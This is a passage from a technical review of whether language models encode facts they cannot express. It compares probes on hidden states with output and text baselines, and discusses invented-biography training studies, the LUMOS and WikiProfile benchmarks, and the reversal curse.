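Poor grading can also create a false signal. The researchers had first graded answers by whether they contained the right keywords. Under this rule, the text features (0.870) and the probe (0.856) did about equally well. But keywords are part of an answer's text, so a probe that detects wording can predict the grade without detecting correctness. This effect persisted in tests on new kinds of problems, which researchers often treat as a safeguard.

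The same problem affects some standard tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods for detecting false answers on six datasets. In four datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. A simple score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98 on one of these, HaluEval, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A probe that does well on HaluEval may therefore have learned only how the false answers there are phrased.

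However, their results include the best evidence that probes can detect more than wording. On HaluBench, where the models wrote their own answers, the wording score was at chance, while one type of probe had an average AUC of 0.879 across twelve models. On RAGTruth, the other dataset of this kind, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The wording score is a weaker baseline than ten features chosen for the task, so the probe's advantage on HaluBench might shrink against a stronger text-based method.

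Some tests have too few examples to show whether a probe does better than a simpler method. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a selector that used only surface features matched a probe, as the last section described. On a second set of 32 problems, the probe picked a correct solution 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, with about 21 expected by chance. The probe may be better here, but a difference of three problems can easily be luck.

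None of these text baselines directly tests the result from Orgad and colleagues, whose probe picked the right answer 53 percent of the time when Mistral nearly always gave the same wrong one. Their probe chose among answers to trivia questions, and many of those answers differ only in the name they give. Completeness and format therefore matter less than they do for a logical conclusion, though the wording around the name could still differ between right and wrong answers. Testing the ten features on the same 30 samples would show how much of the result they explain.

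### Letters or text in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question also fixes the possible answers in advance, and researchers have two common ways to determine a model's choice. They can give the model only the question and compute the probability of each answer's text, or they can list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters.

This choice can reverse the conclusion. The draft by Armstrong and colleagues described earlier compared their hidden-state direction only with the probability of the answer's text, and the direction did far better. Their October 2026 abstract, which has a different title, covers 12 models and four benchmarks and adds the lettered format. Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark on the three benchmarks that test knowledge, the direction beat answer-text probability in 34 but lost to the best lettered output in all 36,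 by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, did not follow this pattern.

Someone who tried only text scoring would have inferred hidden knowledge in almost all of these results, even though the models' own choice of letter was more accurate than the direction. Text scoring does badly for reasons given in the first section. For example, it splits an answer's probability among different wordings, while the lettered format puts all of that probability on one letter.

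The lettered format has another advantage, because the model sees all the options at once and can compare them. A fair test would also take the hidden states from the lettered prompt. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, did this. They trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the hidden state at the end of such a prompt, and compared them with the option the model chose. The table shows how many points more accurate the probe was:

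| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.2 | -0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | -0.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 9.3 | 29.3 |

On four of the five knowledge benchmarks, the probe gained almost nothing. This study and the one by Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that on ordinary knowledge questions with lettered options, the output contains about as much information as a simple linear readout of the hidden states.

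The large gains on the other two benchmarks may not all come from hidden knowledge. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the right option for about half the questions, because the information given isn't enough to answer them. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the topic, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. A model that chooses one option too rarely throughout a benchmark resembles the model that always answers YES. A fixed bonus for "undetermined" might close much of the gap, and would be worth trying before training a probe.

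Results on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. Its questions invite a popular but wrong answer, so a model that has learned both the misconception and the truth may well give the misconception a higher probability. But Park and colleagues trained their probe on questions from the same benchmark, so it could have learned how correct options tend to be worded. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUC of 0.69 from wording alone, which shows that wording partly predicts which options are correct.

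Park and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers match the probe's. They trained a second probe to predict which option the model would choose, then adjusted the hidden state as little as possible so that the second probe's scores matched the first's. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the probe's 76.3 percent. Qwen improved only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1 percent. When Qwen wrote its answers without seeing any options, a version of the adjustment raised accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent. So at least a little of the effect carries over to questions without lettered options, where the probe can't rely on the style of the correct option.

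In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that probes that use a direction in the hidden states detect which answer the model prefers, whether or not it is correct. This would explain why such probes can beat text scoring but not scoring by option letters. They measured the preference from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options, and trained probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Probes trained on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer did better than text scoring on new questions. Those trained on pairs in which it preferred the wrong answer did worse than text scoring, although their training labels were accurate.

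Yu and colleagues trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, with the one the model preferred as the positive example. On new questions, the probe still picked correct answers more often than text scoring did on two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and SafetyBench. This makes sense if models usually prefer correct answers, because a probe that detects preference could then be mistaken for one that detects truth. Such a probe would also find little that the model's probabilities for the answer letters did not already show.

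Other studies do report gains from hidden states on multiple-choice questions. Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025), in *InnerThoughts*, trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the hidden states of all layers at the last token. The network was considerably more accurate than the model's own answers on a set of hard benchmarks, and sometimes improved accuracy about as much as training the model itself. But the network learned from labelled questions, so part of the gain may come from learning the task, as it would if the model were trained.

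The gain from hidden states also depends on how much of the model's output the baseline includes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* tested whether hidden states help predict if Llama-3.1-8B answered a multiple-choice cybersecurity question correctly. Adding them to a baseline built from several output signals raised the AUC by 0.060. Llama usually wrote an explanation along with its choice, and when the baseline also included the full response, the gain fell to 0.039. The gain hardly changed for a Qwen model that usually wrote only a letter.

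### Whether this explains the 40 percent gap

The misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Their P(True) score compares the letters A and B, which stand for "correct" and "incorrect", so it is a margin in another form:

P(True) = σ(z(A) − z(B))

A model that accepts answers too readily raises every candidate's margin by the same amount, so the candidates stay in the same order and K doesn't change, even if the amount differs between questions. A minor exception occurs when the model accepts nearly everything, because many scores are then very close to 1 and rounding can create ties, which count as failures.

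*Inside-Out* therefore already compares the probe with the main baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe still did better. Its relative lead there was 14 to 57 percent for models of seven to nine billion parameters, much larger than on the logic problems, where it was about 9 percent for the 0.6B model and under 1 percent for the 8B model. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because an AUC over all problems also compares answers to different questions.

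A poorly chosen threshold can make an output score fail without affecting the ranking, but other problems do affect it. Some names are more probable than others whatever the question, so the score may favor a familiar company like BMW over an obscure one. Yan and colleagues corrected a similar fixed preference for "unknown", but here each answer has its own offset. One could estimate that offset from the name's probability after an uninformative question, then subtract it.

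The letters may also be a problem. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. P(True) can't have failed this badly in *Inside-Out*, where it was the best of the three output scores, but the letters might still have weakened it. An easy way to check would be to use the words "correct" and "incorrect" as labels instead.

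The results on lettered options suggest a stronger test than P(True), which judges each answer by itself. Armstrong and colleagues found that the best lettered output beat their direction on every knowledge benchmark. Since K is a share of pairs, one could show the model each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, labeled with letters, and count how often it picks the correct one. Each pair would have to appear in both orders to cancel any bias toward one letter. If the model did as well as the probe, the 40 percent gap would mostly reflect a weak output score.

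Cues in the text of the answers could also produce a gap in K, because they differ between answers to the same question. This explanation has less support in *Inside-Out* than on the logic problems. The word-based classifiers described earlier did no better than guessing in *Inside-Out*, while the ten text features beat the probes on the logic problems.

It is also unclear how far results on logic apply to facts. A logic problem contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to judge it as valid or invalid. To name the maker of an obscure bus, the model has to retrieve a possibly weak link from its parameters and pick the right name from among hundreds. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic problems in English, and only models of up to eight billion parameters. The multiple-choice benchmarks are closer to factual recall, but they show the right answer among three or four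 options, so the model only has to recognize it.

Results for less common facts suggest the opposite. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. The advantage was clearest for less common statistics, and the researchers found it in language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They could also beat the written answers by training only on other statistics. However, they compared their estimates with the number the language model wrote, and the model's probabilities for other numbers might have contained some of the same information.

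## Facts known to be in the training data

In most of the studies described so far, researchers could not tell whether the facts they tested were in the model's training data. When Gemma names BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus, for example, the right answer may have appeared in its training data many times, once or never. Researchers can know what the data contained if they add invented facts to it themselves, or if the model's developers have published the data so that it can be searched.

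### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. A program wrote one biography per person, with one sentence for each fact, always in that order. Only the first sentence contained the person's name. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions about all six facts for half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

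The models had learned the biographies almost word for word, and correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99 percent of the time. But they answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, but still got only 33 percent right. A model more than five times as large, which read the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

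Accuracy rose to 41 percent with five differently worded biographies per person, and to 96.6 percent when the sentences also came in random order. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training also raised accuracy, to 86.6 percent with only one biography per person.

To see where the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li ran biographies through them and trained nearly linear probes on the final layer's hidden states. They applied the probes at six points in each biography, just before each fact appeared, to predict all the facts still to come. In a model trained on one biography per person, the employer probe was right about 2 percent of the time, close to chance, until the token just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. The model had apparently learned to produce "Meta Platforms" from the birth date, city, university and field of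 study that preceded it. In a model trained on varied and shuffled biographies of each person, the probes predicted nearly every fact right after the person's name.

Another probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely followed the models' accuracy on questions, which makes sense because a question also supplies little more than a name. If a fact is tied to the rest of the biography, a model does not retrieve it from the name alone.

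A failed probe therefore does not show that the model lacks a fact. The model could write Anya's employer in the right context, so it had stored the fact, but neither a question nor a probe given her name retrieved it. By the definitions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, this fact would be encoded but not known.

The failure may be less common in models trained on ordinary text, because varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people without them. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each, and asked questions about only these people in the further training. Accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their text had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

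### What later training experiments added

*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with existing models of about three to four billion parameters. Some were trained on the biographies before the questions, and others on both together. All of them stored the biographies, but the models with mixed training scored over 38 points higher on questions about new people. The researchers then trained a probe to extract a fact from the hidden state that a question produces, and applied it to the state that the matching biography produces. In the models trained in two stages, the probe could extract many facts from the biography's state but not from the question's, which shows that the models held those facts but the questions led to a different internal state.

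Memorising facts word for word does not always make them hard to retrieve. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented pairs, such as a person and their mother, joined only by a meaningless token. The model then answered 36 percent of ordinary prompts about the pairs correctly. One more pass over half of the pairs, using a single natural wording, raised accuracy on the other half to 76 percent. This may have worked much better than in the biographies because the name came almost directly before the answer, so the model could not learn to rely on other sentences. The better results for birth dates in the biographies fit this explanation.

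Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, brought the method closer to normal training. They inserted between one and 256 copies of each biography into 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, and trained models of one and eight billion parameters. After 16 copies in the smaller corpus, the larger model almost always supplied a missing detail when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. Reworded copies improved the results from the name alone, at least when there were many.

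Wei and colleagues also found that facts in the training text do not always end up in the finished model. When they inserted the biographies only during the first quarter of training, the model no longer retained them at the end. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and a model could memorise one detail of a biography but not another.

Sometimes the fact was never in the training text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, found that only 35 percent of the web pages that helped answer factual test questions were in the final training corpus. Filters had removed another 24 percent, and the original collection had missed the remaining 41 percent. In a separate experiment on encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers, adding rewritten versions and questions gave a test score 6.9 points higher than repeating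 the same text. The expected gains did not appear in longer training runs, and the developers' explanation was that each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text.

### Counting names in a public corpus

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and a public training corpus. They took passages from web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers in the corpus, identified entities such as people, places and concepts, and counted exact matches for each name in the whole pretraining corpus. They then compared the most frequent entities, the "head", with "tail" entities whose names appeared exactly once.

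Another language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote a four-option question from each selected passage. OLMo 2 answered every question 11 times, once by greedy decoding and ten times by sampling at temperature 1. The reported accuracy is the average over all 11 answers, and guessing would average 25 percent.

For facts the models could not have seen, Ye and colleagues used questions about events after March 25, 2025, some from a news quiz called RealTime QA and others based on Wikipedia articles about current events. Some of these might still be answerable from older knowledge, so they asked each of the three models every question 11 times, without answer options, and removed any question that a model got right even once.

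The 32B model answered 80 to 83 percent of questions from the corpus correctly, but only 44 percent of the filtered questions about later events. Part of this difference comes from the filter, which kept only questions that the same models had failed. Without the filter, the model's accuracy on current events was 61 percent, and the gap between current events and web facts from the corpus fell from 36 to 20 points. On RealTime QA, however, accuracy was slightly lower without the filter, at 42 percent.

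### Whether 84 and 54 percent can be compared

*LUMOS* reports as its main result that the 7B model chose the right option 54 percent of the time on facts about rare entities, while a linear probe on its hidden states scored 84 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these facts but fails to express them. With the 32B model, accuracy rose to 68 percent and the probe's score stayed at 84, roughly halving the gap.

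However, these percentages measure different things. The 84 percent is the probe's average score for the correct answers, not the share of questions on which it ranked the correct answer first. A probe that scored all four options at 0.84 would get the same result without distinguishing between them. This is unlikely, because the probe learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but the average alone can't rule it out.

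On academic facts, the 32B model's average probe score was 71 percent and its accuracy was 83 percent. The two figures can't be compared directly, because if they were on the same scale, the model would be expressing more knowledge than it contained.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and probe scores are not directly comparable, so they compare rankings instead. Among 24 combinations of model, prompt and entity frequency, rare facts in the 7B model ranked 23rd for accuracy but ninth for probe score. But common facts in the 32B model ranked first for accuracy and last for probe score, so a difference in rank is not good evidence of a failure to retrieve facts either.

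They also report a fairer comparison, using a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe that scores all four options and picks the highest, so its accuracy can be compared directly with the model's. For rare facts, the probe was right 76 percent of the time in the 7B model and 79 percent in the 32B model. These figures are 22 and 11 points higher than the accuracy of the models' own answers, which supports the claim that the gap narrows with scale.

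Even here, the scoring favours the probe, because the probe makes one choice per question while the model's accuracy includes ten random samples. If the model gives the right option the highest probability but picks another in four of its 11 answers, it gets only 64 percent of the credit for that question. The 7B model was also less consistent on rare facts than the 32B model, so some of the narrowing may come from the sampling.

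### The same probes on unseen events

A probe score needs to be compared with a baseline, the score a model could get without knowing the fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) calculated this baseline for biographies they had invented, as the best result a model could achieve if it knew how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about any particular person. They counted only performance above this baseline as knowledge. In *LUMOS*, the questions about later events can serve as a rough baseline.

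On the filtered questions, the average probe score was 61 to 64 percent for the 7B model and about 51 percent for the 32B model. The probe's 84 percent on rare facts is well above this. But the rare facts had not gone through the same filter, so the unfiltered questions about later events are the better comparison:

| Questions | Model | Model's accuracy | Average probe score | Accuracy of the probe's choice |
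|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 7B | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| | 13B | 60.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| | 32B | 68.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| Current events, unfiltered | 7B | 47.5 | 80.8 | 67.1 |
| | 13B | 52.6 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| | 32B | 60.5 | 83.0 | 75.0 |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 7B | 24.6 | 41.6 | 37.6 |
| | 13B | 32.0 | 55.7 | 43.4 |
| | 32B | 41.8 | 51.2 | 45.6 |

The average probe score is almost as high for current events as for rare facts, although the current events happened after the models' training data ended. When the probe chooses among the options, it also beats the model by similar margins, 20, 22 and 14 points for current events and 22, 17 and 11 for rare facts. So a probe can score about 84 percent, and clearly beat the model's own answers, on questions whose answers were mostly not in the training data.

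The probe may be detecting which option is plausible given what the model had already learned. It may also be responding to the wording of correct options, since Villuri and colleagues showed that simple features of the visible text can match or beat a probe. RealTime QA gives a much lower baseline, so the result depends heavily on the choice of unseen questions. *LUMOS* shows that a probe can often choose better than the model, but it does not show that this happens because the model stored a fact and failed to retrieve it.

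The contrast in how well the models judged their own answers has a similar weakness. The 32B model's judgments were right 84 percent of the time for academic facts and 53 to 55 percent for the filtered later events. But 83 percent of its academic answers were correct, so approving every answer would have been about as accurate. The 7B model's judgments on academic facts were right only 28 percent of the time, close to the 24 percent it would have reached by rejecting every answer. This looks like the misplaced threshold from the previous section. Ye and colleagues note that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

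### What a name in the corpus proves

A name can appear in the training text without the fact being tested. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that counts of names can overstate how often a model has seen a fact. *LUMOS* partly avoids this problem because Qwen wrote each question from a passage in the corpus, so the fact should appear there at least once if Qwen read the passage correctly. For common entities, however, the count still doesn't show how often the fact appears.

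Searching the training data for an exact name may undercount a rare entity because the search misses other spellings. *LMEnt* (2025), which links mentions to entities, found a few more passages about rare entities than text matching did. If a name was counted only once, a few more passages would multiply the estimate of the model's exposure. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which counts exact copies of sentences in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, treats its counts as a minimum, partly because the models finished pretraining on a separate collection of text that the paper's index does not cover.

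A model would also usually need more than one mention of a fact to recall it reliably. In the 360-million-parameter models trained for *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, multiple-choice accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Still, in *Hubble*, a single copy of a factual test question raised accuracy on such questions somewhat. OLMo 2 trained on far more text, which the *Hubble* results suggest would weaken the effect of one copy.

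Some of the correct answers about rare entities are probably informed guesses. The *LUMOS* prompts include an example question about whether the church of St. John in the Wilderness in Nainital, India, is modern, Gothic, Baroque or Renaissance. Someone who had never heard of the church could guess "Gothic" from knowing that Nainital was a British hill station. The 7B model's accuracy on rare facts was 54 percent, only six points above its accuracy on unfiltered current events.

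A fairer test would filter both sets of questions the same way, keeping only rare facts that all three models fail to produce without options. If the probe then chose the right option more often for rare facts than for later events, the case that models store facts they fail to retrieve would be much stronger. The two sets would still differ in date, and Kazei warns that a probe may only be detecting that a question mentions a recent year. His dataset therefore includes obscure questions that the model gets wrong even though they are about events before the cutoff, which were probably covered in its training data.

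## Frontier models tested through their answers alone

In February 2026, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion published *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which introduces the WikiProfile benchmark. WikiProfile needs only a model's answers, so it also works for commercial models. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact (the title's empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it (the lost key).

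### One fact, two tests

The rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage that states it, cut off just before the club's name, and let the model continue. Chat models sometimes continue a text sensibly without mentioning the fact, so a second version replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the club. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either version.

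A fact counts as known only if the model correctly answers four questions about it without seeing the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for whichever part of the fact comes second in the article, such as where Oasis played their first show. The other two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds like something a person would type.

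The model writes eight answers to every question at temperature 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades them. Answers that are only partly right or impossible to grade drop out, which leaves

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model passes a question if *g* is above 0.5. If it gives five correct answers, two wrong ones and one too vague to grade, *g* is 5/7, or 0.71. With this threshold, one lucky answer in eight is not enough for a fact to count as encoded.

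The researchers ask the four questions once with thinking and once without. They always test encoding without thinking, to give the model less opportunity to work out the answer from other facts. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
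| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact has ten questions, including multiple-choice versions of the four knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million answers.

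### Nearly everything encoded, much less recalled

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for eight of the models. It leaves out inference without encoding, which accounts for at most 1 percent of facts in any of these models.

| Model | Encoded in total | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
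| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95 percent. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26 and 34 percent of all facts despite encoding them. Thinking lowers these figures to 11 and 12 percent. By this measure, most of the facts these models still get wrong are ones they have stored. The pattern is weaker in GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5 but encodes and recalls fewer of the facts.

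In the Gemma 3 family, larger models directly recall a much greater share of the facts they encode. Dividing direct recall by the encoded total gives 6 percent at 1B, 24 percent at 4B, 37 percent at 12B and 47 percent at 27B. Recall failures still rise from 13 percent of all facts in the smallest model to 32 percent in the largest, but only because the larger models encode many more facts that they can then fail to recall. Encoding failures fall from 85 to 23 percent. Calderon and colleagues take these two trends as a sign that making a model bigger improves what it stores more than what it can access, but the comparison doesn't adjust for how few facts the 1B model encodes.

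### How much of the gap the definitions create

A fact needs one pass out of two to be encoded and four out of four to be known. Calderon and colleagues chose this deliberately. In their view, a single success in the original context is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas real knowledge should not depend on how someone phrases the question. The two rules would still produce a gap if the passage made no difference at all. Suppose a model passes any of the six tests with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

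encoded = 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

That is a gap of 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's, even though all the tests are equally hard. Independence is unrealistic, because a model that passes one wording of a question will usually pass the other. If a model always passed or failed both wordings together, and did the same with both versions of the passage test, the figures would be 0.90 and 0.81. The real models presumably lie between these extremes.

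GPT-5's results show roughly how much the strict rule matters. GPT-5 answers both direct questions correctly for 82.9 percent of the facts it encodes, so it fails at least one for 17 percent. Requiring the reversed questions as well raises the failures to 35 percent, so about half of its recall gap comes from asking for the fact in the opposite direction to the passage. The 17 percent is the better estimate of what the passage contributes, although it still compares passing one of two passage tests with passing both direct questions. The same data should give a cleaner estimate, because the second passage test repeats the direct question with only small edits, and comparing the two would isolate the effect of adding the passage.

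The researchers did check several other parts of the design. They raised the cut-off from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be correct, and the best models still encoded nearly all the facts. Recall failures accounted for more of the errors under stricter cut-offs, as expected, since a fact has to pass four questions. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2 percent of 4,160 answers. With eight answers per question, sampling variation changes the percentage of facts passed by less than half a percentage point.

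They also checked for bad questions by hand. Four strong models had all failed at least one question on 237 facts, and 43 of these facts were dropped as faulty. A sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed contained three errors. Benchmark errors probably cause a few of the remaining recall failures, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

Phrasing had no statistically significant effect in any of 104 comparisons, which shows that the formal and everyday wordings were about equally hard on average. But the requirement of four passes depends on models passing both wordings for the same facts, which this result does not show.

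### What the passage gives away

In WikiProfile, a fact counts as stored if the model completes the passage correctly, but the model may do so because the passage makes the answer easy to guess. Sok and colleagues faced the same problem with their first-token cues, so they called the errors that a cue corrected "cue-recoverable" and treated whether the model had stored the fact as a separate question.

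The instructions for building the benchmark forbid answers that are easy to guess. One of their examples is a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, followed by a blank for the country. "South Africa" is a poor choice because a model can fill it in without knowing anything about Airlink. But the instructions also require the passage to point strongly to a single answer, which conflicts with making the answer hard to guess. They rate "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a passage that introduces Liam Broady as "a British professional", although a model that had never heard of Broady could well guess it. Later checks removed many trivial facts, perhaps including ones like this.

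The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, completed only 14 percent of the passages, which suggests that the text doesn't usually give the answer away. The model writes fluent English but can store few facts, so it should have done better if context were usually enough. A larger model is better at guessing from context, however, so this doesn't settle how many of GPT-5's successes are guesses. Passages about events after a model's training data ended would provide a baseline, as the questions about later events did for the probes in the previous section, but WikiProfile has no such control.

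The passage tests seem to miss few facts that a model holds. In every model, fewer than 0.5 percent of facts failed both passage tests but passed all four questions when the model answered without thinking.

Independent evidence also supports the distinction. The *Hubble* models did much better when given the rest of a biography than when given only the name, and guessing can't explain that, because the details were invented.

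Testing encoding on Wikipedia facts favours the models, because developers tend to give Wikipedia priority in training data and other sites are most likely to repeat an article's opening paragraph. Even the least popular facts in WikiProfile come from a Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other sources, so the figure of 95 to 98 percent is not an estimate of the share of all facts in the training data that these models retain.

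### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models mostly hold rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. The usual explanation for models' worse answers about obscure subjects is that they never learned the facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points.

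Differences in percentage points are misleading here because an encoding score of 99.5 percent is almost at the maximum. Encoding failures rise elevenfold, from 0.5 percent for popular facts to 5.5 percent for rare ones, while recall failures rise by a factor of less than 2.5, from 15.4 to 36.7 percent. The recall gap was clearly larger than the encoding gap in all models except Gemma 3 12B, 4B and 1B, whose encoding scores are far from the maximum. But the recall gap was also larger in Gemma 3 27B, which encodes only 76 percent of the facts, so encoding scores near the maximum can't be the only reason for the difference.

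Rare facts might also be stored more weakly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings, and tested them after every pass through the data. All the models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. At some points they judged answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off.

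A model could therefore pass an easy test and fail a hard one on a fact that it saw only a few times, or early in training. The easier test in WikiProfile is completing the original passage, so some of its recall failures may involve facts that the model has only half learned, which are neither missing nor fully stored but inaccessible. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from larger models and more data than from better use of what models already encode, but more exposure during training might be the simplest remedy for half-learned facts.

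### The reversal curse

The reversed questions in WikiProfile relate to an older finding from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts that always appeared in one order. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the right person from the description 96.7 percent of the time but could produce the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the sentences put the name first, the model gave the right description for half of the names but never gave the right name for a description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help.

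GPT-4 showed a milder version of this failure with real people. It could name the parents of well-known celebrities 79 percent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for the child, it was right only 33 percent of the time. They called this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

In their August 2026 summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues write that "the reversal curse is a recall problem." They dispute the earlier interpretation that a model which learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 recalls 82.9 percent when the questions are direct and 74 percent when they are reversed, and 12 of the 13 models show a gap in this direction. When the models chose from four options, however, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models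 they were easier. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the reverse link should have trouble in both formats.

But a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, had already run an experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They trained several models on the same kind of invented celebrities and tested them with and without options. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B:

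| Order in training | Question asks for | Score without options | Correct with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9 | 28.1 |

The score without options is the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, so the two columns are not on the same scale. The second row matches WikiProfile: the model rarely answers the reversed question unaided but usually picks the right answer from the options. The third row is surprising because the model can name the person without help, yet does little better than guessing when choosing among four names.

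Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70 percent of cases. This works if the training text put the name first, but if it put the description first, the model can't get from the name to the description and fails even though it has stored the fact. A link that worked in both directions would have helped in the third row as well. Success with options therefore shows that a model can use the link it learned, but not whether it also has one in the other direction.

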